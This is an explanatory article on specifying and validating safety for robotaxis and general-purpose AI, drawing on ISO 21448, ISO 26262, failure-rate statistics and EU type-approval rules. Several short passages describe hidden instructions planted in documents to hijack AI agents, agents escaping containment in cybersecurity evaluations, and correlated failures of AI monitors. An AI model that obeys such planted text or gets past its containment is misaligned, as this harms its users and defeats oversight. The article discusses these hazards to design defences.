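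Testers can avoid much of the extra testing if they know the triggering condition. Suppose that one encounter in 1,000 happens in heavy spray. To show that spray adds at most one joint miss per million encounters, testers have to show that both sensors miss the same person in at most one of every 1,000 encounters in heavy spray. That takes 3,000 encounters on a test track with hoses and dummies, but 3 million on ordinary roads. Pan and colleagues recommend this kind of accelerated testing, which focuses on the conditions where failures are most likely or most severe. The dummies and hoses have to resemble real people and real spray closely enough, and the method covers only shared causes that somebody has identified.

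### Can anyone write such a list for general-purpose AI?

A robotaxi at least has a fixed job. People ask the same language model to write code, explain a contract and advise on medication, and the harm from a wrong answer is different each time. Khlaaf argues that the sheer number of applications has made it intractable to evaluate the risk of general-purpose models. She proposes to borrow the operational design domain from driving. For AI, it would have five headings:

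- the application, such as health or finance;
- the people involved, including users and those whose data trained the model;
- the "vector" through which harm could arise, such as the training data or the interface;
- protected characteristics, such as race or disability;
- assets, such as data and money.

Assessors would go through the combinations and write an entry for each hazard they find. They would score its severity and frequency, then add mitigations and rescore it until the remaining risk was acceptable. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a program that recognises skin cancer was trained on images that underrepresent some groups of patients. The trigger is its use on a patient who isn't white, and the effect is a higher risk of missing a cancer. She scores this 2B, the second-highest of four severity levels and the second-highest of five frequency levels.

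The list is long even for a single application. Khlaaf's main subheadings for the other four categories give 8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 6,384 combinations, though assessors could dismiss most of them quickly. The missing failure rate is a more serious gap. Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihood outside the scope of her paper because the design of a learned model determines how it learns but not what it learns. The "B" is therefore a judgement, though for a tool with one use, someone could replace it with a measurement. A hospital could run the program on images of darker skin from patients with known diagnoses and count the missed cancers.

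Safety cases for general-purpose models can use the same approach if they name a use. One of the 2026 papers on safety cases uses "acceptably safe for document summarisation" in approved business settings as its example claim. The robotaxi's eight fields fit this use quite well. One failure mode would be that a contract summary leaves out the termination clause. The triggering condition might be that the clause is in an annex, and the hazard is that a manager signs without knowing about the clause. Lawyers could check 1,000 such contracts, and if they found no omissions, the 95% upper limit on the omission rate would be about three in 1,000. A simple program could detect omissions by checking that the summary mentions every type of clause on a list, and the fallback would be to send the contract to a lawyer.

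Another 2026 paper gives the example of a claim that a model "poses low risk to critical infrastructure". By contrast, a developer who says only this leaves nearly all eight fields blank.

Some failures of general-purpose AI don't have a stable rate. Pan and colleagues include hidden instructions in their table, as when somebody plants text in a document to make an AI agent do something its user didn't ask for. If one document in 10,000 would fool the agent, the failure might be very rare in ordinary use, but an attacker who finds such a document can send it every time. ISO 21448 leaves cyberattacks to a separate standard. An entry for this failure mode should still include how much damage a successful attack could do, because engineers can limit the damage even when they can't estimate the rate.

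Fallbacks also need care, because a company may be tempted to use one AI system to check another. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. A second copy of the summariser might well overlook the same annex, just as two sensors can miss the same pedestrian in spray.

Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general-purpose model, rather than one assessment that covers everything. Aviation authorities similarly approve a particular aircraft design under specific requirements, and they have no procedure for approving vehicles in general. A company could then make a precise claim about its contract summariser while saying nothing about the safety of the underlying model as a legal adviser or a chemist. People will still use the model in ways that nobody listed, and Khlaaf would agree that a specification for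 document summarisation doesn't establish much about the model as a whole.

This works only as far as the company can enforce the restriction. A robotaxi can check its position against a map and stay inside its district. It is much harder to tell whether a question about a contract has turned into a request for legal advice. ISO's standard for cars requires engineers to consider misuse they can reasonably foresee, and a chatbot company can certainly foresee that people will ask about their medication. By that standard, prohibiting such questions in the terms of use isn't enough.

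Restricting what a system can do is easier than restricting what people can ask it. Pan and colleagues advise developers to specify an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but to give it no more authority than an untrusted account on a computer network. Permissions should come from a separate program that the agent can't override. If the contract summariser can only read files in one folder and return text, a hidden instruction can't make it send money, even if the model would otherwise follow that instruction. The summariser could still produce a misleading summary, so the specification still has to include that failure mode.

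But the restriction can fail. Pan and colleagues cite recent cybersecurity evaluations in which AI agents got past their nominal containment and affected real systems, while the developers had reduced or disabled the ordinary safeguards. They give this failure mode its own row, which lists unintended network access as one cause, traffic across the boundary as a warning sign, and automatic isolation as a control. A company that relies on restricted use also needs such a row, with a failure rate and the evidence for it.

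## What if the dangerous failure is one nobody has thought of?

A specification covers only the failures that someone thought of. The robotaxi's table listed five errors the car could make about a pedestrian, and somebody could always add a sixth. One objection to demanding such a list is that a list with good results may mislead as much as a vague claim does. A reader who sees forty failures, each with a low rate and a working fallback, may assume there are no others, while someone told only that the car is "reliable" has reason to realize how little she has learned.

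No list is complete, so the objection is partly right. But a list is easier to prove wrong than a vague claim. If the robotaxi hits somebody in a way the list leaves out, anyone can see that the company missed it, whereas a company that promised only 99.99% reliability can attribute any crash to the other 0.01%. Engineers can also estimate, within limits, how much a list is missing.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

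ISO 21448, the standard on functional insufficiencies, explicitly covers unknown dangers. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains that the standard places every relevant driving scenario in one of four areas, depending on whether engineers know about it and whether it makes the car behave hazardously. The examples here are invented.

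| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Somebody uses a well-lit crosswalk, and the car stops | Somebody in dark clothing crosses an unlit road, and the car may miss them |
| Unknown | A carnival float nobody planned for turns up, and the car gives way | A situation nobody has imagined turns up, and the car handles it badly |

Engineers can assess each known hazardous scenario and change the design until the risk is acceptable. They can't do this for unknown scenarios, so the standard calls for statistical evidence that the total risk from them is low enough. Testers drive on real roads and vary the conditions in simulation, partly at random, to find new hazardous scenarios that engineers can then work on. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, counts 16 methods that the standard suggests for evaluating the remaining risk.

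Reichenbächer and colleagues point out that an area's size represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A company could therefore find half of its unknown hazardous scenarios and remove hardly any risk, if the ones it found were mild or very rare.

Some companies deliberately search for unknown scenarios. Smith's *Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns* describes a tool at Kodiak, a developer of driverless trucks, that adds realistic errors to the signals inside the truck's software during simulation and steers the search towards collisions. Using it, Kodiak found that the software could misjudge the speed of stalled vehicles, a failure it estimates would have taken tens of thousands of miles of real driving to appear once. The account is promotional and gives no data, but the method is sensible. However, fatal crashes are far rarer than this failure, and finding it doesn't show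 that the tool can find much rarer failures.

### When there are too many rare situations to fix

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that finding and fixing failures one at a time may hardly reduce the total. In a talk on testing driverless cars, Koopman (2018) imagined a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and whose makers test it for a billion miles. They should see about 1,000 surprises. What they gain by fixing them depends on how many kinds there are:

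- If there are 100 kinds, each arising once in 100 million miles, testers see each kind about ten times. With luck, engineers fix them all.
- If there are 100,000 kinds, each arising once in 100 billion miles, testers see only about 1% of them. Even if every fix works, the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

If there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, the fraction still unseen after *n* miles is e^(−n/100 billion). Halving the rate of surprises would take 69 billion miles of driving, which would take a fleet of 1,000 cars about 400 years, driving day and night at 20 mph.

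Koopman calls this a *heavy tail*, meaning a huge number of situations that are each rare but together carry too much risk to ignore. These situations can be mundane. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop and then go once the way is clear. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign up, the car should wait until the worker turns it round. The training data might contain plenty of people, poles and stop signs but not this combination.

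The 100,000 kinds are an illustration, not a measurement, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. The number of kinds also depends on how general the fixes are. If the car learns to brake for any solid object in its path, engineers don't need separate fixes for sofas, ladders and escaped cows. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) accepts that generalising from observed cases to whole classes of unusual situations will help. His argument is strongest against a company that only drives its cars, waits for failures and patches each one.

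A dangerous situation that arises once in 100 million miles may well be missing from 100 million miles of driving data. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, conclude that developers will have to launch with considerable uncertainty. They would allow this only if practicable testing and sound engineering support a reasonable expectation of safety, and if the company then investigates near misses without waiting for fatal crashes. ISO 21448 also requires a plan for monitoring cars in service, and some regulators impose similar legal duties. Monitoring can find dangers that no test could, but other road users bear the risk until it does.

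### Estimating how much is missing

Testers could use their logs to tell Koopman's two cases apart. With 100 kinds of surprise, nearly every kind would appear several times. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would each be the only one of its kind.

The *Good–Turing method*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, turns this observation into an estimate. If a log contains *n* failures, and *f*₁ of them are of kinds that appear only once, the probability that the next failure will be of a new kind is approximately

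f₁ / n

If 30 of 200 logged failures are of kinds seen only once, about 15% of further failures will be of new kinds. This estimate comes from comparing each logged failure with the other 199. For 30 of the 200, or 15%, none of the others is of the same kind, so that kind would have been new to someone who had seen only the rest of the log.

The estimate is rough. If another ten kinds appear exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of 8% to 22%. The estimate is also a share of failures, not of trips. If the 200 failures happened in 10,000 trips, about 0.3% of further trips would have a failure of a new kind.

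Like the zero-failure bound, the method assumes that future driving resembles the driving in the log, failures are independent, and the software stays the same. The last assumption causes a particular problem here. If engineers fix each failure as soon as it appears, no kind can appear twice, and the formula will give 100% as the share of new kinds no matter how good the car has become.

The result also depends on how finely testers divide failures into kinds, because finer divisions make more failures count as new. A failure that would be new if testers distinguished every street corner and cloud might be just another "perception error" under broader categories. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show the effect in data from motion sensors worn by people doing everyday activities. When they divided the data more finely, from 14 states to 44 and then 78, a larger share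 fell into states with too few examples. When they divided it more finely still, about 95% of the probability was in states with fewer than five examples.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests a more useful way to divide failures into kinds. A developer can count a failure as new if the existing fixes and safeguards wouldn't have dealt with it. Two failures to detect a pedestrian would then be of the same kind if the same fallback would have saved both pedestrians.

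A developer who checks the estimate every day and launches on the first good day will sometimes launch because of luck. To account for this, Li and colleagues replace the simple formula with a betting game. Suppose a gambler starts with £1 and bets that fewer than 10% of sessions will contain a new kind of failure. With one choice of stake, her money grows by 5% after every session without a new kind and shrinks by 45% after every session with one. If the true figure is exactly 10%, the bet is fair, and she has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. If she reaches it, perhaps after 62 sessions in a row without a new kind, the developer can be 95% confident that the figure is now below 10%. The guarantee holds whenever the developer stops, because seeing more failures can only reduce what remains unseen. The full method averages over many stakes and starting times.

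Li and colleagues tested it on about 5,000 recorded sessions of people using AI coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 kinds. On average, they needed 3,045 sessions to show that fewer than 10% of further sessions would contain a new kind of failure. That is a weak guarantee, since the agents had failed in only about 15% of sessions.

*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) uses a related idea, the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many packets a collector must open to get every card in a set. The paper works in reverse, starting from the size of a dataset to find which categories of highway scenario it almost certainly contains. For example, about 9,900 independently sampled scenarios are enough to be 95% confident of having seen every category that makes up at least one in 1,000 scenarios. But this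 doesn't measure how common the rarer categories are in total, and Koopman's harder case consists entirely of those. The categories also describe traffic, such as a car cutting in, rather than failures.

Neither method measures severity. The 15% of failures that are new could all be needless stops, or one of them could kill somebody. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that no amount of sampling can bound the expected harm if an event too rare to detect could cause unlimited damage. Pal and colleagues propose weighting each state by its consequences, but that requires knowing the consequences of states that rarely appear in the data. This could work for a foreseeable gap such as "cyclist, at night, in fog", but not for a danger nobody has imagined. Testers could count only the serious crashes, but there are usually too few. If a fleet has had four, all of different kinds, the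 formula implies that every future serious crash will be of a new kind.

### Were the failures on anybody's list?

In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi braked hard but struck her. It stopped, lost track of where she was, and then pulled over, dragging her underneath (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*). Cruise later lost its licence to operate in the city, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, think its poor initial response to the incident probably contributed.

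According to Koopman and Widen, the company tried to portray the event as a freak accident that no one could have foreseen. Bloomfield and Rushby give that view some support when they ask whether any training set would have included pedestrians being thrown under the wheels. Koopman and Widen reply, in effect, that a car shouldn't move until it has located the person it just hit. The sequence of events was unusual, but an engineer could have foreseen the failure mode "drives off while an injured person is unaccounted for" without imagining the other car. The engineer would also have had to question the fallback of pulling over, which is normally sensible after a collision but caused more harm here.

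Koopman and Widen write that another robotaxi, following a long bus with a pivot in the middle, tracked the front half, ignored the back half despite having detected it, and drove into it. Any list of perception failures should include misjudging the position of the vehicle ahead. The list more likely lacked the condition that triggered the failure, a bus that bends. Such buses are common in many cities, which is why Koopman defines an edge case by what the training data lacks rather than by what people find unusual.

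Waymo's recall over stopped school buses is different, because the danger was well known. Its cars had driven past buses that had stopped for children, which American drivers learn not to do. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* report about a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's cars to stop for its buses. He says the cause is still unsettled, but he suspects end-to-end learning, because when developers train a system as a whole instead of building it from separate parts, it can be hard to work out which new data will correct an unwanted behavior.

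The school bus case suggests that naming a failure mode isn't enough, but it supports asking for a specification with a measured rate. If a company had to report how often its cars passed stopped school buses before and after each fix, it couldn't treat the extra training as a solution until the rate fell.

### Guarding against the hazard

Engineers can sometimes protect people without knowing how the learned software will fail. They add a *guard*, also called a monitor, a separate and simpler component that checks the software's next action and overrides it if it would be dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. Conventional navigation and guidance systems check its position and turn it back at the boundary. The guard would respond the same way whether the AI steered the drone toward the boundary because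 of a software bug, a misread landmark or something nobody has thought of.

This reduces the incompleteness problem, because there are far fewer hazards than ways of causing them. But someone still has to identify the hazards. The guard, for example, won't stop the drone from hitting another drone inside the boundary. In their other 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby say hazard analysis is one of the most difficult and failure-prone steps in engineering a critical system.

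The protection a guard gives depends on the accuracy of its information. A self-driving car uses its sensors to build and update a model of the road and everyone on it, then plans its actions from that model. Engineers can write a conventional program, the guard, that checks whether a planned action is safe according to the model. If the perception software misses a pedestrian, she isn't in the model, and the guard will approve driving through the place where she is standing. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore think the guard's program can be verified, but the protection it gives is not assured.

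The guard can have its own simple sensor instead. A forward radar connected to the brakes doesn't need to distinguish a person from a bicycle or a fallen ladder. This seems to be the best answer to Koopman's 100,000 kinds of surprise. There may be countless ways to get into danger, but in the last second a car can do little except brake or swerve. Testers can also stage the danger without knowing why the main software might fail to see an object. If they put objects in the car's path 300 times and the guard stops the car every time, they can be 95% confident that it fails no more than about 1% of the time in those conditions.

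However, many accidents aren't forward collisions. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US government study that sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories. They also cite American Automobile Association tests in which existing emergency braking systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against side collisions at junctions.

Suppose the robotaxi's main software makes a dangerous mistake once every 100,000 hours, and 80% of these mistakes would lead to a forward collision. A guard that prevents 99% of those collisions reduces the rate of dangerous mistakes that get through to about one every 480,000 hours. A perfect forward guard would reduce it only to one every 500,000 hours. Once the guard works well, extending it to other hazards matters much more than making it better at preventing forward collisions.

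A forward-braking guard wouldn't have prevented the dragging in San Francisco either, since the car had already stopped. A contact sensor might have, by locking the brakes after any collision until a person had checked around and under the car. It would need to detect only the impact, not the pedestrian. But a stopped car can also cause harm. Koopman and Widen report that San Francisco's fire department recorded 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with emergency crews. Nobody showed definitively that any of these incidents had injured a person, but a delayed fire engine is a hazard that a list of collisions would leave out.

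Simple guards are also crude. One that detects only an "obstruction" will brake hard for an empty cardboard box. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow a solution from nuclear power stations, where a control system handles normal running, a limitation system intervenes when conditions drift, and a simple, thoroughly verified shutdown system is the last resort. In a car, a second AI system could monitor for danger and change lanes early, so that the emergency brake rarely has to act. They would claim little more than that for the second AI system, because it may fail on the same scenes as the first. They also suggest using different guards for different conditions, such as radar and braking in dense traffic, and longer-range sensing with speed control on a motorway. Another verified component would then have to identify which conditions the car is in.

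The same limit applies outside driving. If an AI system writes a railway timetable, a conventional program can check that no two trains occupy the same section of track, however the AI produced the timetable. A guard against racial bias in loan decisions is harder to build. Bloomfield and Rushby note that if the records don't include race, the guard may need a learned model to infer it, and that model can be wrong too.

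Robotaxi companies also use people as a safeguard. The car can request help from a remote assistant when its software is uncertain, for example, about whether a traffic light is red. Koopman considers this help essential for now, except in very restricted conditions, because people are much better at making sense of something they have never seen. But the car has to detect that it needs help, and learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The assistant then needs enough time and information to understand the scene, including whether someone might be under the wheels. A power cut could also cause hundreds of cars to need help at once, and they would have to wait for a few assistants.

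## How do vehicle standards turn acceptable risk into a number?

Nobody can list every danger in advance, so ISO 21448 requires evidence that the remaining risk is low enough, and someone has to decide how low that is. The robotaxi examples so far have used a limit of one fatal event in 10 million hours. This follows a footnote in a European regulation, where it is only a suggestion. Other vehicle standards contain stricter figures, but for much narrower events.

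### Integrity levels for broken parts

ISO 26262, the standard for faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, starts from a *hazardous event*. This is a malfunction combined with a driving situation, such as the power-steering motor stopping on a bend. Engineers rate each event on three scales:

- severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries);
- exposure, from E0 to E4, for how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction could hurt someone;
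- controllability, from C0 to C3, for how hard it would be for the driver or anyone else involved to avoid the harm.

The ratings determine an *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL), from A to D. A quick way to find the level is to add the three ratings. The maximum of 10 gives ASIL D, while 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. If the sum is below 7 or any rating is zero, ordinary quality management is enough.

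Suppose engineers rate the steering event S3 and E4. In an ordinary car, the driver can still turn the wheel with some effort, so they might choose C2, which makes the total 9 and the level ASIL C. The robotaxi has the same steering motor but no driver, so its rating is C3 and its level is ASIL D. Removing the driver therefore tends to raise the levels.

The engineers then write a *safety goal* for the event, such as "the steering must keep working while the car is moving", and the goal takes on the event's ASIL. At the higher levels it comes with limits on random hardware failures. Texas Instruments (2020), a chip maker, lists them:

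| Level | Hardware failures that violate the goal | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | at most 1 in 10 million hours | at least 90% | at least 60% |
| ASIL C | at most 1 in 10 million hours | at least 97% | at least 80% |
| ASIL D | at most 1 in 100 million hours | at least 99% | at least 90% |

The single-point metric is roughly the share of hardware faults that are harmless on their own or that a safety mechanism handles. The latent metric is roughly the share of those faults that can't stay hidden until a second fault makes them dangerous. Infineon, another chip maker, gives the same hourly limits from the standard's 2018 edition, in a table where the title describes them as a "possible source" for a target. According to *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018), that edition averages the hourly figure over the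 system's operational lifetime, so an ageing part could exceed it near the end.

Each limit applies to one named safety goal. In Compliance Magazine explains that the hourly figure covers only random hardware failures that violate the goal. The steering computer could fail at ten times the ASIL D limit and still meet it if nine out of ten failures left the steering working. The limits on separate goals also add up, so a car with 20 ASIL D goals, each exactly at its limit, would violate one of them every 5 million hours on average.

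The driver-assistance practitioner's target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour matches the figure for ASIL D. If the target came from ASIL D, it is much weaker than a limit on every kind of failure would be, because ISO 26262 sets no hourly limit for software. A higher ASIL instead requires software to be developed and checked more rigorously.

Aviation also ties its numbers to particular failures. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, describe how aircraft engineers sort failure conditions into five categories of severity and must keep each catastrophic one below one in a billion hours. (SOTIF stands for "safety of the intended functionality", the subject of ISO 21448.)

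### Acceptance criteria and validation targets

ISO 21448 deals with dangers that arise when nothing is broken, and it doesn't use ASILs. Engineers need an acceptance criterion for any hazard that could cause harm and that people can't generally control. Putze and colleagues call this a step backwards from ISO 26262 because it ignores exposure and reduces severity and controllability to yes or no, and they find no reason in the standard for the change. They also point out that a hazard can be controllable "in general" and still hurt somebody occasionally. One advantage of ignoring exposure is that engineers can't dismiss a danger at this stage just because it arises rarely.

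The standard defines an *acceptance criterion* as a "criterion representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk", and a *validation target* as a "value to argue that the acceptance criterion is met". For example, an acceptance criterion could be at most one fatal event in 10 million hours, and a validation target for it could be 30 million hours without a fatal event, on unchanged software and representative roads. The criterion limits harm but doesn't specify how to test, so a company that used simulation or staged encounters would need different targets for the same criterion.

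A company can follow ISO 21448 without producing a number. Putze and colleagues find that the standard's main clauses allow engineers to assess every risk qualitatively, though its example criteria are mostly quantitative. A number wouldn't be enough on its own, because the standard also requires that no known scenario could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users. If the robotaxi killed fewer people than human drivers overall but often failed to stop for wheelchair users, it would not meet this requirement.

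### Four ways to choose a criterion

ISO 21448 names four principles a company can use to set its criterion for acceptable risk. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out the data each principle needs.

*Globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), French for "globally at least as good", compares a new system with the one it replaces. If human-driven taxis in the same city are involved in one death every 8 million hours, that rate becomes the robotaxi's limit. The limit can also come from the criteria for comparable systems that are already established, so once one robotaxi is well established, the next could be held to its standard instead of the human one.

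*Minimal endogenous mortality* (MEM) allows a new technology to add only a little to the risk of dying from natural causes at the age when that risk is lowest. Suppose the natural rate is 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year, and the robotaxi may add 5% of that, or one death per 100,000 people a year. This allows at most one death in 30 million hours of riding for somebody who rides for 300 hours a year, and one in 150 million for a courier who rides for 1,500 hours. Because MEM limits the risk to each person, the people who use the system most determine how strict the hourly limit is.

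Under the principle *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), a risk is acceptable only if the company couldn't reduce it further at a reasonable cost. Suppose an extra sensor costs €2,000 per car and would prevent five deaths over the life of a 10,000-car fleet. That is €4 million for each death prevented, and someone has to judge whether it is reasonable. If the sensor's price later halves, a car without it may no longer be acceptable. ALARP therefore doesn't give a fixed number, and it can require improvements to a car that is already safer than human drivers.

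*Positive risk balance* (PRB) requires automated driving to cause less harm overall than comparable human driving. Suppose human drivers would have killed ten people over a certain distance. Over the same distance, a robotaxi avoids eight of those deaths but causes five of a new kind, for example by driving into the back of an articulated bus. Its total is seven, so it passes. Critics object that a lower total can hide who bears the new risk. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) reports that PRB is attracting more attention than the other principles, and that a new ISO standard for automated driving builds on a German ethics commission's 2017 recommendations.

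The choice of comparison matters as much as the principle. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the aim of all four as a risk no greater than that of "a competent human driver (or incumbent system)". Those two risks can differ greatly, since the incumbent system includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

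### From accident statistics to test hours

ISO 21448 gives a worked example for automatic emergency braking, a system that brakes if the car is about to hit something. The hazardous behaviour is braking when there is nothing to hit, which could cause a vehicle behind to run into the car. Betschinske and colleagues reconstruct the example's calculation, but the figures here are invented.

The benchmark is the average distance between rear-end collisions in human driving, *B* = *M*/*A*, where *M* is the total distance vehicles cover in a year and *A* is the number of those collisions. *M* and *A* are uncertain, so the standard suggests using the upper bound for *M* and the lower bound for *A*, which gives the strictest result. If vehicles cover at most 600 billion km and have at least 240,000 rear-end collisions, *B* is 2.5 million km. With a safety factor of 2, the acceptance criterion becomes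 one needless braking in 5 million km.

The zero-failure bound turns this into a validation target of 3 × 5 million = 15 million km with no needless braking, at 95% confidence. At an average of 50 km/h, that is 300,000 hours. A hundred test cars driving eight hours a day would take just over a year to complete them.

The target is strict in one way, because most needless braking doesn't cause a collision. The standard therefore lets engineers work out how often the car may brake needlessly before it reaches the accepted rate of collisions:

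accepted rate of the behaviour = accepted rate of harm / (P(exposure) × P(no control) × P(severity))

Suppose a vehicle is close behind in 20% of cases, and its driver fails to stop in 10% of those cases. All collisions count, so the severity term is 1. One needless braking in 50 then causes a collision, and the accepted rate rises to one needless braking in 100,000 km. The required test distance falls to 300,000 km, or 6,000 hours, which the hundred cars could finish in about a week.

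Almost all of that reduction depends on the 20% and the 10%. The standard's example treats such figures as known from field data, but Putze and colleagues argue that they can depend on the system. If heavy traffic causes errors in the car's radar, the car will brake needlessly mostly when somebody is close behind. If somebody were close behind 60% of the time instead of 20%, a car that met the relaxed limit would cause a collision every 1.7 million km, three times as often as the criterion allows.

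Putze and colleagues also object that the example assumes only one hazardous behaviour can cause the harm. In their own example, a sheet of ice slides off the roof of a lorry. An automated car could be hit because it failed to see the ice and followed too closely, or because it swerved badly when the ice fell. The accepted rate of injuries from falling ice has to cover both behaviours.

If the car brakes needlessly even once during the test, it fails. Betschinske and colleagues say that the company can't then extend the test, because this gives a bad car a second chance to pass. The company can decide before the test to allow one needless braking, but it must then drive about 4.7 times the criterion's distance instead of 3 times. If it starts with the shorter test and switches to the longer one only after the car brakes needlessly, a car that does so slightly more often than the limit allows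 will pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

The calculation gives a practical test distance for emergency braking because rear-end collisions are common. For deaths, the same steps give impractically long distances, and standards writers know this. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of the new ISO standard on cars that drive themselves but still need a human who can take over. In the draft, a "similar amount of real-world test driving" as for current driver-assistance systems "seems appropriate". That amount might be sensible, but it isn't derived from an acceptance criterion for deaths.

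### The European figure

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for type-approval of fully automated vehicles. An authority must give this approval to a design before the manufacturer can sell it. The regulation covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles on fixed routes between hubs, and automated valet parking.

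The regulation defines "unreasonable risk" as an overall level of risk, for occupants and other road users, that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Matching human drivers is therefore enough, so the definition is closer to GAMAB than to a positive risk balance. Point 7.1.1 of Annex II requires the manufacturer to define the acceptance criteria and derive validation targets from them. The manufacturer must take into account, where available, accident data, the performance of "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles", and the state of the art in technology.

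A footnote to the words "accident data" gives an "indicative" criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, which "could be considered" for market introduction. The criterion is based on accidents involving buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. The manufacturer may use another metric if it can show that the risk is not unreasonable compared with similar services.

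Manufacturers choose their own acceptance criteria, but they have to defend the choice. The application form contains a declaration that the system is "free of unreasonable safety risks", which by itself would be as vague as a claim of 99.99% reliability. But the form also has entries for the acceptance criteria, the validation methods, the results and their uncertainty, and the authority can check them. A single compulsory figure would also suit some vehicles badly, because a fixed rate of deaths per hour allows slower vehicles more deaths per kilometre. At an average speed of *v* km/h, one death in 10 million hours equals 100/*v* deaths per billion km.

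| Vehicle and average speed | Deaths per billion km |
|---|---|
| Valet parking, 5 km/h | 20 |
| Campus shuttle, 15 km/h | 6.7 |
| Robotaxi, 32 km/h (20 mph) | 3.1 |
| Mixed driving, 50 km/h | 2 |
| Motorway truck, 80 km/h | 1.25 |

For mixed driving, the figure of 2 deaths per billion km is stricter than the current EU average. Roughly 20,000 people die on EU roads each year, so to match that figure vehicles would have to cover 10 trillion km a year, or 22,000 km for each of the EU's 450 million residents, including children. If they cover 4 trillion km, or about 9,000 km per resident, the rate is 5 deaths per billion km. The comparison is rough, partly because the 20,000 include some cyclists and motorcyclists who died in crashes that involved no car, bus or truck. Kalra and Paddock used the American rate for 2013, which comes to 6.8 deaths per billion km.

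The hourly figure is lenient for slow vehicles. It would allow a parking system three times as many deaths per kilometre as that American average, although a car at 5 km/h should kill very few people. In their guidance on the regulation, Ciuffo and colleagues acknowledge that an aggregate target doesn't reflect particular uses or vehicle types. They suggest deriving a threshold for each use from the nearest human-driven service, such as taxis for robotaxis and buses for shuttles. Each threshold could be based on deaths per kilometre or per trip, injuries, collisions, or the energy of impacts. If no data exist for a comparable service, the regulation doesn't require the manufacturer to use non-comparable data.

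### What changed in 2026

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026, mainly for automated valet parking. Until then, manufacturers could register at most 1,500 fully automated vehicles of one type in the EU each year. The European Commission considered it appropriate to lift that limit, starting with valet parking, once more technical requirements were in place, and the amendment adds these in a new Annex V. It also widens the definition of valet parking to include cars that a person cannot drive, and rewords several other definitions. It does not change Annex II, so the footnote with the 10⁻⁷ figure remains.

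Annex V limits the car to 30 km/h and sets no death rate of its own. It requires the car to avoid all collisions with people or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in its path in the direction of travel. Testers place the "smallest relevant object" in eight kinds of location, including behind a curve and at the top and bottom of ramps, and check that the car stops. The manufacturer specifies the size of this object, which represents the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Unless the authority questioned that size, a car could pass with an object the size of a standing child and still fail to detect a toddler sitting on the ground. The tests can check only a sample of the situations that the requirement covers.

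### Requirements first, then a threshold

Ciuffo and colleagues describe two parts to demonstrating that the vehicle itself is safe. The manufacturer first shows that the system meets explicit requirements, some general and some tied to particular traffic scenarios. It then shows that the remaining risk is below a threshold. An audit of how the company manages safety runs alongside both.

Under the scenario requirements, the car must not hit a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h, if the car is travelling at no more than 60 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car may hit her, but it must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. The robotaxi that detected a person half a second late slowed only from 50 to about 35 km/h, so it would fail even this milder requirement.

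For vehicles that cut in, the European Commission states how much warning obliges the car to avoid a collision. The measure is *time to collision*, the time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed. The limit depends on the speed *v* at which the car is closing on the other vehicle, and the published values match

time to collision = v / 2β + ρ + τ / 2

where β is the braking rate, ρ the delay before the car starts to brake, and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force. At a closing speed of 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), with β at 6 m/s², ρ at 0.1 s and τ at 0.3 s, this is 1.39 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds. The car must avoid the collision if it has more warning than that and could see the other vehicle at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. If passengers are standing, the limit rises to 3.63 seconds, because the calculation then assumes much gentler braking. An automated bus may therefore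 have collisions that an automated car must avoid.

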